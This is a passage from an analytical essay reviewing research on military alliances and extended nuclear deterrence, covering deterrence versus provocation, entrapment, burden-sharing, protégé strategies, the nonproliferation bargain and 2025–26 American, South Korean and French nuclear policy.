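
In *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015), Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers challenged the finding that defense pacts deter. They tested an older idea, "steps to war", which holds that an alliance alarms the other side, which then arms itself or looks for allies, and that each move makes war more likely. They divided history into ten-year windows, noted whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared the amount of conflict before and after.

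Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* summarizes the results for 1816 to 2000. More disputes and wars followed the formation of an alliance before 1945, while fewer disputes, but not fewer wars, followed after 1945. Kenwick and his co-authors tried to account for states seeking allies when they expect trouble, but acknowledged that they had not fully solved this problem and so could not say that the alliances caused the conflicts.

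Leeds and Johnson (2017) replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that their result holds under many of the changes their critics made. They argued that the change that overturns it may suit a test of the steps-to-war theory but does not suit a test of deterrence. They also pointed out that both sides could be partly right.

The reply is persuasive on the main point. Comparing a state with its own past controls for the permanent dangers of its location, but not for a growing threat. If a state signs a pact in year five because its neighbor has begun to rearm, years six to ten may well be worse than years one to four even if the pact helps. But Leeds and Johnson's comparison of states with and without pacts has its own weakness. Many of the pacts are old, and an alliance that provoked an early war may not have lasted long enough to contribute many peaceful years to the data.

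In *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* (2017), James Morrow used data from both camps in the debate, with a formal model to identify which cases could be used to distinguish provocation from deterrence. The evidence suggested that alliances provoke only when the two opposing sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and otherwise deter. A plausible explanation is that an established enemy learns little new about the signatories' intentions from a pact against it, while a state with no such history may be shocked by one.

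Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, tried to account for selection directly. Campbell used Johnson and Leeds's data for 1816 to 2000 to estimate two equations together, one for whether a state had a relevant defense pact and one for whether it was attacked, and allowed unmeasured causes to influence both. The apparent effect of alliances then disappeared in both directions.

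This method needs something that makes alliances more likely but has no other connection with attacks. Campbell used infant mortality, on the theory that a government under pressure to spend on public services will rely on allies for some of its defense. But high infant mortality can also be a sign of a weak state that looks easy to attack. Campbell adjusted for income, civil war and military strength, which may not remove that connection. The study is a good reason to doubt the size of earlier estimates, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero.

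The results also depend on which alliances are counted. Miles Williams found no clear effect in a simple test for 1816 to 2014, described in the textbook chapter *Alliances and War*. But Williams counted a target as protected if it had any defensive ally. Johnson and Leeds had left out secret treaties, which cannot deter anyone, and treaties that would not apply against the particular attacker.

Researchers disagree less about nuclear guarantees than it seems. Even Kenwick and his co-authors found fewer disputes after new alliances in the nuclear era. The effect on full-scale war remains in doubt because such wars have been too rare in that era to provide much statistical evidence.

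### Does protection make the protégé bolder?

A guarantee could cause war through moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the losses. A protected state might provoke its neighbors because it expects its patron to do much of the fighting. Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, argue that some alliances do raise the risk of conflict, especially when the protected state wants to change the status quo and can count on support whatever it does.

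Benson has also argued, with Adam Meirowitz and Kristopher Ramsay, that moral hazard can make a protégé safer. A weak state on its own might give in to a demand, and an aggressor who expects this will make one. With a patron's resources behind it, the same state is more willing to fight back. Benson and colleagues conclude that this willingness may help deter the aggressor from starting a crisis at all.

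Narang and Mehta (2019), in *The Unforeseen Consequences of Extended Deterrence*, looked for moral hazard in the crisis behavior of states between 1950 and 2000. They found no evidence that having a nuclear protector made war, or lower-level fighting in which both sides used force, more likely. But they found that opponents of protected states made larger concessions to avoid a fight.

An example shows how protection can have this effect. Two countries dispute a territory worth 100. Without a patron, the protégé has a 40 percent chance of winning a war in which each side suffers losses worth 20. War is worth 40 − 20 = 20 to the protégé, which will accept any settlement that gives it more. Its opponent expects 60 − 20 = 40 from war, so it will give up as much as 60 to avoid one. Now suppose a patron raises the protégé's chance of winning to 60 percent and takes on half its losses. War is then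 worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the protégé and 40 − 20 = 20 to the opponent, which will give up as much as 80.

The two can still settle, but the range is now 50 to 80 instead of 20 to 60. The protégé gets more without a war if both sides understand how the odds have changed. The width of the range has also shrunk from 40 to 30, because the patron would bear part of the protégé's losses in a war, so there is less room for error.

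Narang and Mehta's result is reassuring about the guarantees that states actually gave, but those patrons had chosen their protégés with some care and could restrain them in a crisis. The result is weaker evidence about what would happen if a patron protected a reckless state unconditionally. In *The Patron's Dilemma*, a talk on a book about nuclear umbrellas, Mehta (2023) argues that whatever makes extended deterrence work also increases moral hazard, and that a patron can limit the hazard only by leaving some doubt about its commitment. This is nearly the opposite of Schelling's advice, and it gives patrons another reason to keep loopholes in their treaties.

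### New guarantees and a changed balance of power

The data on nuclear guarantees contain thousands of yearly observations but few independent decisions. Norway's guarantee in 1976, for example, was much the same as in 1975. Three countries supplied all the nuclear deployments that Fuhrmann and Sechser counted. The estimates are averages over promises that a few patrons made, mostly during the Cold War.

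A treaty can also become a weaker deterrent over time, even if its text stays the same. Johnson, Leeds and Ahra Wu found that deterrence depends on allies' military strength and foreign-policy positions, as Rice University reported in *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). Researchers who record only whether a treaty exists would miss a patron's relative decline or a quarrel between the allies.

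American policy in 2026 is a case of this kind. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), the latest National Defense Strategy keeps the nuclear guarantee to NATO but expects the allies to take responsibility for conventional deterrence. The article also says the administration's threat to annex Greenland, a Danish territory, damages American credibility. Cold War data offer little guidance on whether an outside enemy would still believe a patron's promise to defend allies it had threatened. The Soviet Union invaded its allies Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but those cases show how a patron kept control of its bloc.

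An opponent may also attack before a new guarantee takes effect. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why this has rarely happened, even though an alliance can sharply shift the balance of power. They argue that prospective allies can offer the opponent concessions, and can make such a bargain possible by limiting the alliance's power or how quickly they put it into effect. If they are right, past alliances were rarely met with attacks partly because they were carefully designed, and a government that suddenly announced a sweeping guarantee could not count on the same result.

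Most of these studies measure military force by one state against another, which also limits their use as evidence about promises to protect an ally from other threats. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) attributes the mixed results of research on nuclear weapons and conflict to the neglect of indirect conflict. A challenger that is afraid to invade an ally may arm rebels there instead, and a dataset of attacks between states could record that as a success for deterrence. A guarantee against sabotage or cyberattacks would have to deter mainly acts of this sort, and the record of defense pacts provides no estimate of how often it would succeed.

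## What do strong and weak allies give each other?

Iceland has no army, yet it was a founding member of NATO in 1949. The United States promised to help defend it and gained no soldiers in return. But Iceland lies beside the sea routes between North America and Europe, and from 1951 it let American forces operate from there. The American promise is hard to explain as a way to pool strength, because a weak ally adds little to a great power's forces and may draw it into new quarrels.

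### Security in exchange for autonomy

James Morrow's 1991 article *Alliances and Asymmetry* built a theory around trades of this kind. According to Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, Morrow assumed that states want both security, the ability to preserve the parts of the status quo they like, and autonomy, the freedom to pursue changes they want. Allies of similar strength gain security from each other's forces. In an asymmetric alliance, only the weaker state gains security, while the stronger one gains autonomy, for example through bases for projecting power or a say in its ally's policies.

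This difference affects how long an alliance should last. When allies pool their strength, any large change in one member's power upsets the bargain. In an asymmetric alliance, the weak ally's contribution barely depends on its power. Iceland's location, for example, would be just as useful if its economy shrank by half. Morrow therefore expected asymmetric alliances to form more easily and last longer, and data on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965 supported his prediction.

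In 1997, Bennett tested four explanations of how long alliances last, using data on 207 alliances from 1816 to 1984 and a statistical model of the chance that an alliance would end at a given time if it had lasted until then. The results supported key parts of Morrow's theory, and also the view that domestic politics, such as members' types of government and changes of regime, affects how long alliances last. The idea that allies pool their strength did worse, because one of its measures had the expected effect but another had the opposite effect. Bennett also found that alliances became more likely to dissolve as they aged, which counts against the theory that their institutions hold them together. NATO is an exception, having lasted 35 years since the Soviet Union collapsed.

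Great powers may also ally with weak states to protect their trade. Benjamin Fordham's *Trade and asymmetric alliances* (2010) finds that trade between a major and a minor power makes them more likely to form an alliance and less likely to end it. It finds no evidence of the reverse, that forming an alliance increases trade. Fordham's and Morrow's accounts could both be true, because a great power could use its ally's bases to keep trade routes open. But Fordham's argument implies that great powers will choose valuable trading partners, while Morrow's implies that they will choose states like Iceland that can offer bases.

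Japan fits Morrow's theory less well than it once did. Its 1960 treaty with the United States comes close to stating the trade, with one article on defending Japan and another granting bases to American forces. Japan has since increased its military spending in most decades and widened the help it will give. Morrow would expect an ally that grows stronger to demand some of its autonomy back. Yet Miyaoka shows that the area of the American bases hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and that Japan's payments toward their costs have mostly risen. This is possibly because the bases also protect Japan, whose government regards the American troops as a tripwire. If so, hosting a base is partly a benefit, which makes it hard to tell which side is making the concession.

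### The alliance dilemma

A treaty leaves open how far each ally will support the other. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Glenn Snyder argued that an ally cannot easily reduce the risks of abandonment and entrapment at the same time. A state that worries about abandonment can prove its loyalty by backing its ally in disputes or making a firmer commitment. But firmer support can increase moral hazard, and with it the risk of entrapment. If the state keeps its distance, the ally may doubt its loyalty and look for other arrangements.

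*Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) draws on the political scientist Tongfi Kim to argue that a protégé may have strong reasons to fear both abandonment and entrapment, because it can neither make its patron fight nor stop it from fighting. A patron has little reason to fear abandonment, so entrapment is the larger of its two worries even if the danger is small. This corrects the usual scholarly view that protégés worry mainly about abandonment and patrons mainly about entrapment.

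### Israel, the United States and Iran, 2011–2012

A protégé can also use its patron's fear of entrapment as leverage. *Restraining an Ally* (Sobelman, 2018) describes an example, based on public sources and interviews with former Israeli and American officials. In late 2011, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and defense minister, Ehud Barak, began hinting that Israel might soon bomb Iran's nuclear sites.

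Both governments wanted to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but they had different deadlines. Barak said in November 2011 that within about nine months the Iranian program would be too well protected for Israel to destroy. The United States had heavier bombs and could wait longer. If Israel waited too, it would depend on an American president to act later, and Barak told President Barack Obama that "we can't be sure our friend will show up".

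Israel therefore made an attack look imminent. Its military and intelligence service, the Mossad, received orders to be ready to strike within 15 days, and American intelligence reportedly detected Israeli aircraft testing Iran's air defenses. Barak also called off a joint exercise and refused to promise even 24 hours' warning of an attack. The preparations were real, but few people knew whether Netanyahu and Barak meant to attack. Tamir Pardo, who ran the Mossad at the time, later said that if the threat was a deception, at most two people knew.

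The United States tried both to restrain Israel and to reassure it. It watched Israeli air bases and sent senior officials to Israel every few weeks, partly in the belief that Israel would not attack while a visitor was on the way. General Martin Dempsey, the top American military officer, said publicly that he did not want to be "complicit" in an attack. To reassure Israel, Obama said that he did not bluff about using force, and the Pentagon sped up work on a bomb for deeply buried targets.

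Israel did not attack, and Obama refused Netanyahu's request for a public "red line" that would commit him to act. Sobelman concludes that the stronger ally prevailed. But Israel got much tougher sanctions, and got them sooner, than the White House had wanted. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, thought the sanctions might otherwise have taken "another year or so". The war scare also made Washington more interested in secret talks with Iran, which led to a nuclear agreement in 2015 that Netanyahu called a "historic mistake". The case suggests that a protégé can get its patron to act without being able to control what the patron does.

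### How often do allies drag each other into war?

Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every American military conflict in the 65 years from 1948 for signs that alliance commitments had drawn the country in. Although the United States had more than 60 allies, he found only five possible cases: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, Vietnam, Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, the United States had other reasons to get involved or limited its support. He also found four cases in which alliances kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it restrained an ally or went back on a commitment. Patrons avoid unwanted wars partly by writing the loopholes that Reiter found in alliance treaties. Kim, in *The Supply Side of Security*, treats alliances as contracts that exchange policy concessions for military commitments, and a patron with more bargaining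 power can get better terms.

The count is a useful but imperfect measure of risk. It treats Vietnam as a single case despite the war's scale, as Reiter's study does. It also leaves out what a patron gives up to avoid war. The United States stayed out of a war with Iran in 2012, but Israel's threat still changed US policy.

Onea (2024) argues in *How to entrap your protector* that scholars dismiss entrapment too quickly. His main example is the crisis before the Crimean War, when he thinks the Ottoman Empire entrapped Britain by deliberately putting itself in danger of defeat and courting British public opinion. He expects entrapment to succeed when the protégé's loyalty helps the protector compete with other great powers, and when the arrangement is informal, so that the commitment has no clear limit.

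Israel and the United States have no mutual defense treaty, and events since 2025 have revived the question of entrapment. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, *Statement from Secretary of State Marco Rubio* (2025) called the action unilateral and said the United States was not involved. American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear program later that month. In early 2026 the two countries went to war with Iran together. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Did Israel force Trump into war with Iran?* (2026) reports that Rubio told reporters the United States had struck because it expected Iran to respond to an Israeli attack by retaliating against American forces. When a reporter asked whether Israel had forced the decision, he said no, and that the operation "had to happen no matter what".

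The State Department's legal adviser later wrote that the United States was fighting at Israel's request as well as in its own defense, according to The New Republic's *State Department Openly Admits Israel Pushed Us Into Iran War*. President Trump denied that Israel had talked him into the war. The legal statement is weak evidence of motive, because a government lawyer has reason to cite an ally's request when justifying a war. Rubio's first remark is better evidence, but mainly about the war's timing. If Trump wanted to attack Iran anyway, Israel may have determined when the war began without entrapping the United States. Beckley's test would probably miss such a case, since it is designed to find wars caused by formal alliance commitments.

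Beckley thinks the protégés most dangerous to their patrons are strong enough to start a war but too weak to finish it, and he considers the Baltic states riskier than most American allies. Banka (2025) found in *Dangerous allies?* that those states avoided escalation in moments of tension with Russia. Russia is so much stronger that they would have little to gain by provoking it. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, by Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021), reports that American attempts to restrain allies by using aid as leverage have sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

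Protégés fear entrapment even though it is rare. In survey experiments, South Koreans were much less willing to approve American strikes on North Korea if the United States might act alone. Of those who read about a joint US-South Korean strike, 77.5 percent called the United States a credible ally, compared with 34 percent of those who read about a unilateral American one. A unilateral strike worsened their view of the alliance whether it succeeded or failed. Some may have been driven more by resentment at South Korea's exclusion than by fear of war, but they had reason to fear war, because North Korea would probably retaliate against the South first.

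### Who pays for the common defense?

Allies also argue about money. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why the larger members of an alliance tend to pay more than their share. A force that deters a common enemy protects every ally, including those that did not pay for it.

Suppose two allies face the same enemy, and the larger has twice as much to lose. Each unit of defense costs 11, and each additional unit is worth less than the one before.

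| Unit of defense | Worth to the large ally | Worth to the small ally | Worth to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Second | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Third | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Fourth | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Fifth | 8 | 4 | 12 |

On its own, the large state would buy four units of defense and the small state two. Once they are allied, the large state still buys four, which also protect the small state. A fifth unit costs 11 but is worth only 4 to the small state, so the small state buys nothing. The large state gets two-thirds of the benefit but pays the full cost. The alliance also ends up with too little defense, because a fifth unit is worth 12 to the two states together, more than it costs, but neither will buy it alone.

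Real small allies do pay something, partly because their armed forces have other uses, such as guarding borders. The example also assumes that the large state cannot deny protection to an ally that refuses to pay. If the large state can do so, the small ally has reason to contribute. The four units are worth 51 to the small ally. Without the alliance, it would buy two units worth 35 for 22, a net gain of 13. It would therefore pay up to 38 of the total cost of 44 to keep its protection, if it believed the large state would otherwise leave.

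Brian Blankenship argues in The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* that patrons can often use such threats successfully but don't always want to. An ally that can defend itself needs its patron less and is freer to ignore it. In the example, an ally with no forces of its own would lose 51 if the patron left. If it already owned two of the four units, it would lose only 16, so threatening to leave would give the patron much less influence. The patron would save money but lose some of the control that, in Morrow's theory, made the alliance worth having.

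Blankenship therefore expects patrons to press medium-sized allies hardest, because the smallest have little to give and the largest could become strong enough to act independently. He also expects more pressure when the outside threat is severe or the patron is short of resources. Pressure is most likely to work when the ally feels endangered and the patron has obvious reasons to cut back, which make its threat to leave easier to believe. Germany seems not to fit this pattern, because American presidents have repeatedly pressed it to spend more despite its size. They may have worried more about the cost to the United States than about German independence.

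### What a protégé can do

Protégés depend on their patrons, but they have choices too. Fukushima's 2020 dissertation, *Exploitative friendships*, distinguishes four protégé strategies by how much the protégé relies on its patron for security and how willingly it coordinates its military policy with the patron.

| | Reluctant to coordinate | Eager to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| **More dependent on the patron** | Cheap-riding | Rescue-compelling |
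| **Less dependent on the patron** | Autonomy-seeking | Favor-currying |

The small ally in the burden-sharing example contributes less than its share to the common defence, while de Gaulle's France sought autonomy. Fukushima argues that a protégé's choice depends on whether it believes its patron will fight, whether it wants to change the local order by force, and how the local balance of power is shifting.

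Rescue-compelling is the most dangerous strategy for the patron. A protégé uses it when the local balance is shifting toward its enemy and it doubts its patron will help. The protégé stays weak and close to the patron, and tries to ensure the patron cannot stand aside. Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan did something like this in the 1950s when it stationed a large part of its army on small islands just off the Chinese coast. Fukushima warns that this strategy can escalate a crisis and lead to a costly war. Snyder thought a patron could reduce the risk of entrapment by keeping its distance, but if Fukushima is right, backing away from a frightened ally may increase that risk.

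Real protégés can combine these strategies. In 2012, Israel had powerful forces of its own and refused to coordinate its plans, which looks like seeking autonomy, but it was also trying to get its patron to use force. *With or without you* (2025) starts from Morrow's trade of autonomy for security, but treats reducing dependence on the patron as an important goal for the weaker ally even after it has accepted protection. Some protégés even seek nuclear weapons or a second protector.

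A protégé that fears its patron's recklessness has to restrain it without seeming disloyal. Peh and colleagues studied how South Korea tried to do this in three crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. They describe three methods: using the alliance's own channels to argue for caution, asking other countries to support a peaceful outcome, and offering the adversary talks or economic help. Australia, Canada and New Zealand tried persuasion during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, pressing Washington to make Chiang withdraw from the offshore islands. Chiang gave up the Dachen Islands in 1955, and the American navy helped evacuate them, but he kept Quemoy and Matsu, and China shelled both again in 1958.

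## What do allies do when they doubt the guarantee?

De Gaulle doubted American protection and built a French nuclear force. Most allies with such doubts choose something less drastic. They can ask their patron for more reassurance, such as extra troops or a say in nuclear planning, or strengthen their conventional forces so that they depend less on a nuclear threat. They can also look for another protector, or develop the technology to make a bomb without building one, which strategists call nuclear latency or hedging.

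Each of these options has drawbacks. Reassurance comes from the same patron the ally doubts. Stronger conventional forces may convince the patron that it can safely leave. A second protector also faces de Gaulle's question of whether it would risk its own cities to defend an ally. Nuclear latency does not deter an attack by itself. In *The Future of Extended Deterrence with South Korea*, Hersman (2026) warns that South Korean plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel would tempt North Korea to strike first, while South Korea would still have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

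### The nonproliferation bargain

The United States protects its allies partly to keep them from building nuclear weapons. Cha and Choi write in *The United States–Republic of Korea Alliance* that the guarantee to South Korea is meant both to deter North Korea and to offer South Korea an alternative to its own nuclear arsenal. The ally gives up the bomb in return for protection, and if it tries to build one anyway, the patron may threaten to leave.

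In 2014 the political scientists Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber studied the protection half of this bargain statistically and found that states with a nuclear power's guarantee were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The finding has the same selection problem as the studies of attacks on allies, since a patron may prefer to protect states that never wanted a bomb. It also doesn't show whether the allies held back because they felt safe or because they feared losing their protection.

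Gene Gerzhoy argued in 2015 that fear of losing American protection did more to restrain West Germany than the reassurance that protection gave. The country faced a huge Soviet army and doubted the American promise, so the guarantee alone did not end its interest in nuclear weapons. Using declassified documents, Gerzhoy argued that Washington thwarted West Germany's nuclear ambitions by making protection conditional on restraint, a method he calls alliance coercion. West Germany relied too heavily on American forces to risk losing them. In 1969 it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. West Germany may not have been the only such case. *East Asia's Alliance Dilemma* (Sukin and Seo, 2024) cites Alexander Lanoszka's work on how threats of abandonment helped reverse nuclear programs in Japan and South Korea.

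A patron's threat to abandon an ally that starts building a bomb works because the ally would be unprotected until the bomb was finished. *Preventive Nuclearization* (Kim and Jeong, 2025) cites estimates that South Korea would need two to three years to build even a minimal arsenal. Suppose an ally's yearly risk of attack is 1 percent with either a patron or a bomb, and 5 percent with neither. If the bomb takes three years and the patron leaves as soon as work starts, the ally adds about 12 percentage points of risk over those years and ends up no safer than it was with the patron. If the chance of the patron leaving is only 50 percent, the added risk averages 6 points, and the ally is still better off not building.

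The calculation changes if the ally expects the patron to leave in five years whatever the ally does. If the ally waits until then to start, three exposed years are certain and add 12 points. If it starts now, the average is only 6, because there is an even chance the patron will stay long enough for the ally to finish. Kim and Jeong make the general point that a threat of abandonment restrains an ally only while good behavior would keep the patron in place. A patron that talks of leaving anyway therefore gives up some of its leverage.

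An ally that breaks the bargain would face other penalties. South Korea would have to leave the NPT, which only North Korea has done. Hersman expects economic sanctions, the loss of nuclear exports worth more than $20 billion a year, and disruption to the reactors that supply nearly a third of the country's electricity.

### Why do South Koreans who trust the United States want a bomb?

If a credible guarantee reduces the demand for nuclear weapons, people who trust it should want them less. Kim and Jeong tested this with a 2023 East Asia Institute poll of 1,008 South Koreans. About 59 percent said their country should have nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea's arsenal persists, and 34 percent disagreed. Yet 90 percent expected the United States to respond militarily to a North Korean nuclear attack, 34 percent with nuclear weapons and 56 percent by other means.

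The table gives Kim and Jeong's estimates of how much more or less likely people with a given view were to support a national arsenal, after adjusting for their other views, age, income and so on. The Washington Declaration, a 2023 agreement, set up a Nuclear Consultative Group for the United States and South Korea.

| View | Difference in support for a national arsenal |
|---|---|
| The United States would retaliate with nuclear weapons | about 8 points higher |
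| The Washington Declaration is an adequate response to the threat | 16 to 17 points higher |
| The alliance is losing significance as the United States declines relative to China | 8 to 9 points higher |
| The peninsula will be unstable or more tense in ten years | 7 to 9 points higher |
| North Korea is a military threat now | no clear difference |
| The alliance may entangle South Korea in disputes irrelevant to its interests | no clear difference |
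| Economic diplomacy should come first in foreign policy | 9 to 11 points lower |

Kim and Jeong think the explanation is what people expect to happen later. Someone can believe that the United States would fight today but doubt that it will in twenty years, when North Korea may have a much larger arsenal and China may have overtaken the United States. This is a commitment problem, because no president can bind later presidents. Someone with this doubt may want South Korea to start developing a bomb while the alliance still protects it.

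This is plausible, but the poll supports it only loosely. Respondents were asked whether the alliance's significance "is diminishing", not whether it would diminish in future. People who think nuclear weapons are useful may both expect Washington to use them and want Seoul to have some, in which case trust in the guarantee would not be the cause of their support for a bomb. Or trust may make a bomb seem less risky, because people confident of American protection may not believe that the United States would withdraw it as a punishment. Kim and Jeong also cite earlier studies in which, as the standard theory predicts, people with more confidence in the guarantee were less supportive of a bomb.

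Lauren Sukin offers a different explanation, that a credible guarantee can itself cause alarm. She argued in 2020 that South Koreans may fear that the United States would use nuclear weapons against North Korea when they would prefer a conventional response. This fear grows as they take the American promise more seriously, and a national arsenal would let them depend less on a patron that might escalate too readily. Sukin and Seo count this as a form of entrapment, although the allies here share an enemy and disagree about how to fight it.

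Kim and Jeong found no support for Sukin's explanation. They suggest the results may differ because her sample had few older people, though she reported that the effect did not vary significantly with age. A more likely reason is that they asked about disputes irrelevant to South Korea's interests, whereas the fear Sukin describes arises in a war that would matter more to South Korea than to anyone else. Their result is therefore weak evidence against her explanation.

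The explanations call for different remedies. People who expect the United States to leave later need commitments that will outlast a president. More visits by American bombers and nuclear-armed submarines could make matters worse for people who fear unwanted nuclear use. A real say in planning would probably help them more.

The bargain is a theory about governments, so public opinion tests it only indirectly. Kim and Jeong cite a survey of South Korean strategic elites by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, in which only 34 percent favored a national arsenal. Of those opposed, 51 percent said they would reconsider if they saw concrete signs of American retrenchment, such as a troop withdrawal. The people closest to the decision seem to respond to the guarantee roughly as the standard theory predicts.

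### What the American strategy documents say

The Trump administration published two strategy documents in the winter of 2025–26, neither of which uses the term "extended deterrence". The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) calls for a nuclear deterrent that protects the American people, American assets overseas "and American allies". The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026, which *Fleshing Out the America First Framework as Peace Through Strength Projections* (2026) reproduces at length, by contrast refers only to a deterrent "capable of addressing the strategic threats to our country".

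Trachtenberg (2026), in *Parsing the New National Defense Strategy*, says the Pentagon's silence on extended deterrence breaks with every administration since the Second World War. Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official in Trump's first term, warns that this silence may encourage countries such as South Korea to seek nuclear weapons. In *트럼프 국방전략서 빠진 '확장억제'*, Do Hyun-jung of the South Korean newspaper Herald Business notes that the previous strategy, from 2022, named extended deterrence explicitly.

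The defense strategy gives allies "primary responsibility" for their own defense in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula, with "critical but more limited" American support. According to Do, some experts take "critical" support to include nuclear protection. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also read the strategy as keeping the nuclear guarantee to NATO, but that is an inference, since the document doesn't explicitly promise this.

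Omitting a phrase does not cancel a treaty. Rebeccah Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute argues that the National Security Strategy shows no change in core American interests and that allies can build on it. The United States also restated its nuclear commitment to Japan and South Korea in autumn 2025, but that was before the defense strategy came out. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon will not issue a new Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which earlier administrations set out their nuclear policy. It is, however, reviewing its nuclear strategy, and Kurier's *US-Verteidigungsministerium überprüft Nuklearstrategie* (2026) says the review concerns regional wars in which China or Russia threatens or attacks American allies.

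An enemy that looks at present interests and forces, as Press expects, would learn little from a phrase missing from a document. Allies read such documents closely and, as Healey observed, need more persuading than enemies do.

### South Korea's new terms

Trump and President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea met in Gyeongju in October 2025 and agreed on terms, listed by Hersman, that combine several of the options open to an ally that doubts its guarantee. The United States endorsed South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, promised to support civil uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, and reaffirmed its guarantee, including the nuclear part. South Korea promised to spend more on defense, buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030, and lead the conventional defense of the peninsula.

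Enrichment and reprocessing matter because they can also produce material for bombs. Hersman says such steps can stay within both countries' legal obligations and would leave South Korea far short of a usable arsenal. But she says they could make it easier for a later president to go further. They also weaken the pressure half of the nonproliferation bargain, because losing its patron is less dangerous for an ally that can build a bomb quickly. In the earlier example, losing its patron would add 12 points of risk if South Korea needed three years to build a bomb, but only 4 if it needed one.

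Events since then have been mixed. Formosa Deportiva's *Nukes all around?*, a reposted CNBC report, says that in 2026 the two governments opened talks on enrichment and reprocessing, and that Trump ordered a reduction in joint exercises because they sent North Korea a "totally inappropriate and hostile" signal. Congress has restricted large troop withdrawals from South Korea made without consultation.

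### France as a second protector

In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992 and a policy of "forward deterrence", which would let French nuclear-armed aircraft spread out across Europe. CNBC reports that nine countries, including Germany and Greece, have joined. In *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO*, Marcuz (2026) writes that France wants to complement American protection, not replace it.

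In *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, Ford (2026) denies that Macron's plan is extended deterrence. Macron said that France's vital interests do not stop at its borders, but did not commit France to defend anyone else. He also rejected flexible nuclear response, so France would have few choices between doing nothing and a strategic strike. Ford cites the analyst Frank Kuhn, who thinks the main purpose of dispersing the aircraft is to help them survive an attack on French bases. Ford also asks why anyone should believe that France would risk Paris for Tallinn or Warsaw, much as Kennedy asked how France would convince the Germans.

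Even a doubtful French threat could add to deterrence, because an attacker would have to consider how two presidents might respond. If the attacker sees a 5 percent chance that the United States would respond and a separate 5 percent chance that France would, the chance that at least one responds is nearly 10 percent. This assumes that the two decisions are independent. A French response would also do less damage than an American one. The French policy could even do harm if it caused confusion. Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, thinks it will strengthen European security only if France coordinates carefully with NATO, and warns of mixed signals and friction over basing.

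Three other allies are reconsidering their limits on nuclear weapons, though none has decided to build its own. According to the CNBC report, Lithuania and Finland have moved closer to dropping their bans on nuclear weapons on their soil, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan has been reluctant to rule out revising the country's three non-nuclear principles.

### Sharing control or repairing the promise

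Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College argue in Foreign Affairs that allies can no longer rely on the American promise. Glavcom's *Ядерна парасолька США дала тріщину*, a Ukrainian news report, summarizes their case. They say the stakes of the Cold War made the American threat plausible, but the United States now puts its own interests first, and North Korea, with 50 to 90 warheads, will soon be able to threaten American cities. In the simple model of a guarantee, this means *V* has fallen and *K* has risen, and reassuring words would change neither.

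Lind and Press offer South Korea two choices. It could share American nuclear weapons on NATO's model, or leave the NPT and build its own. South Korea already has missile submarines, advanced aircraft and mobile missiles, so it lacks only the warheads. If it chose to build them, Lind and Press want the United States to help protect it during the transition instead of trying to stop it. That would remove the period of vulnerability that makes building a bomb so risky, but other allies would see that the United States had helped South Korea go nuclear instead of punishing it.

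One proposal for Eastern Europe is to widen NATO's nuclear sharing from one "key" to three by adding British and French keys to the American one. Its proponents consider a national arsenal unrealistic there, since even Poland lacks submarines and enough nuclear fuel. Britain and France would each contribute a few dozen warheads, keep control of them in peacetime, and be able to hand them to allies in a crisis. The American president alone could then no longer block every use of the shared weapons. Meanwhile, Poland and the Baltic states have shown the most interest in an American plan to replace part of the US military presence in Europe with nuclear deterrence.

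Nuclear sharing on NATO's current model would not remove South Korea's doubts about Washington, because the American president would still decide whether to use the weapons. Hersman warns that permanent storage sites would be expensive and within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles. Past deployments also added no measurable protection beyond that of a treaty. A three-key system would change who decides, but France would have to hand over warheads, although independence comes before almost everything else in its doctrine. NATO would also need a legal argument for the transfer, because the NPT forbids nuclear powers from giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone.

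Others would rather repair the American guarantee. In *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, Kroenig and Rosenstein call for more deployed warheads and new nuclear weapons for regional wars. Elbridge Colby, who leads the Pentagon's review, reportedly also wants more "credible" regional options. Such options could lower *K* if a president could use a few small weapons without starting an all-out exchange, but nobody knows whether a nuclear war would stay limited. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* argues that more tactical options would increase the risk of nuclear war. If Sukin is right, these options could also frighten the South Koreans they are meant to reassure.

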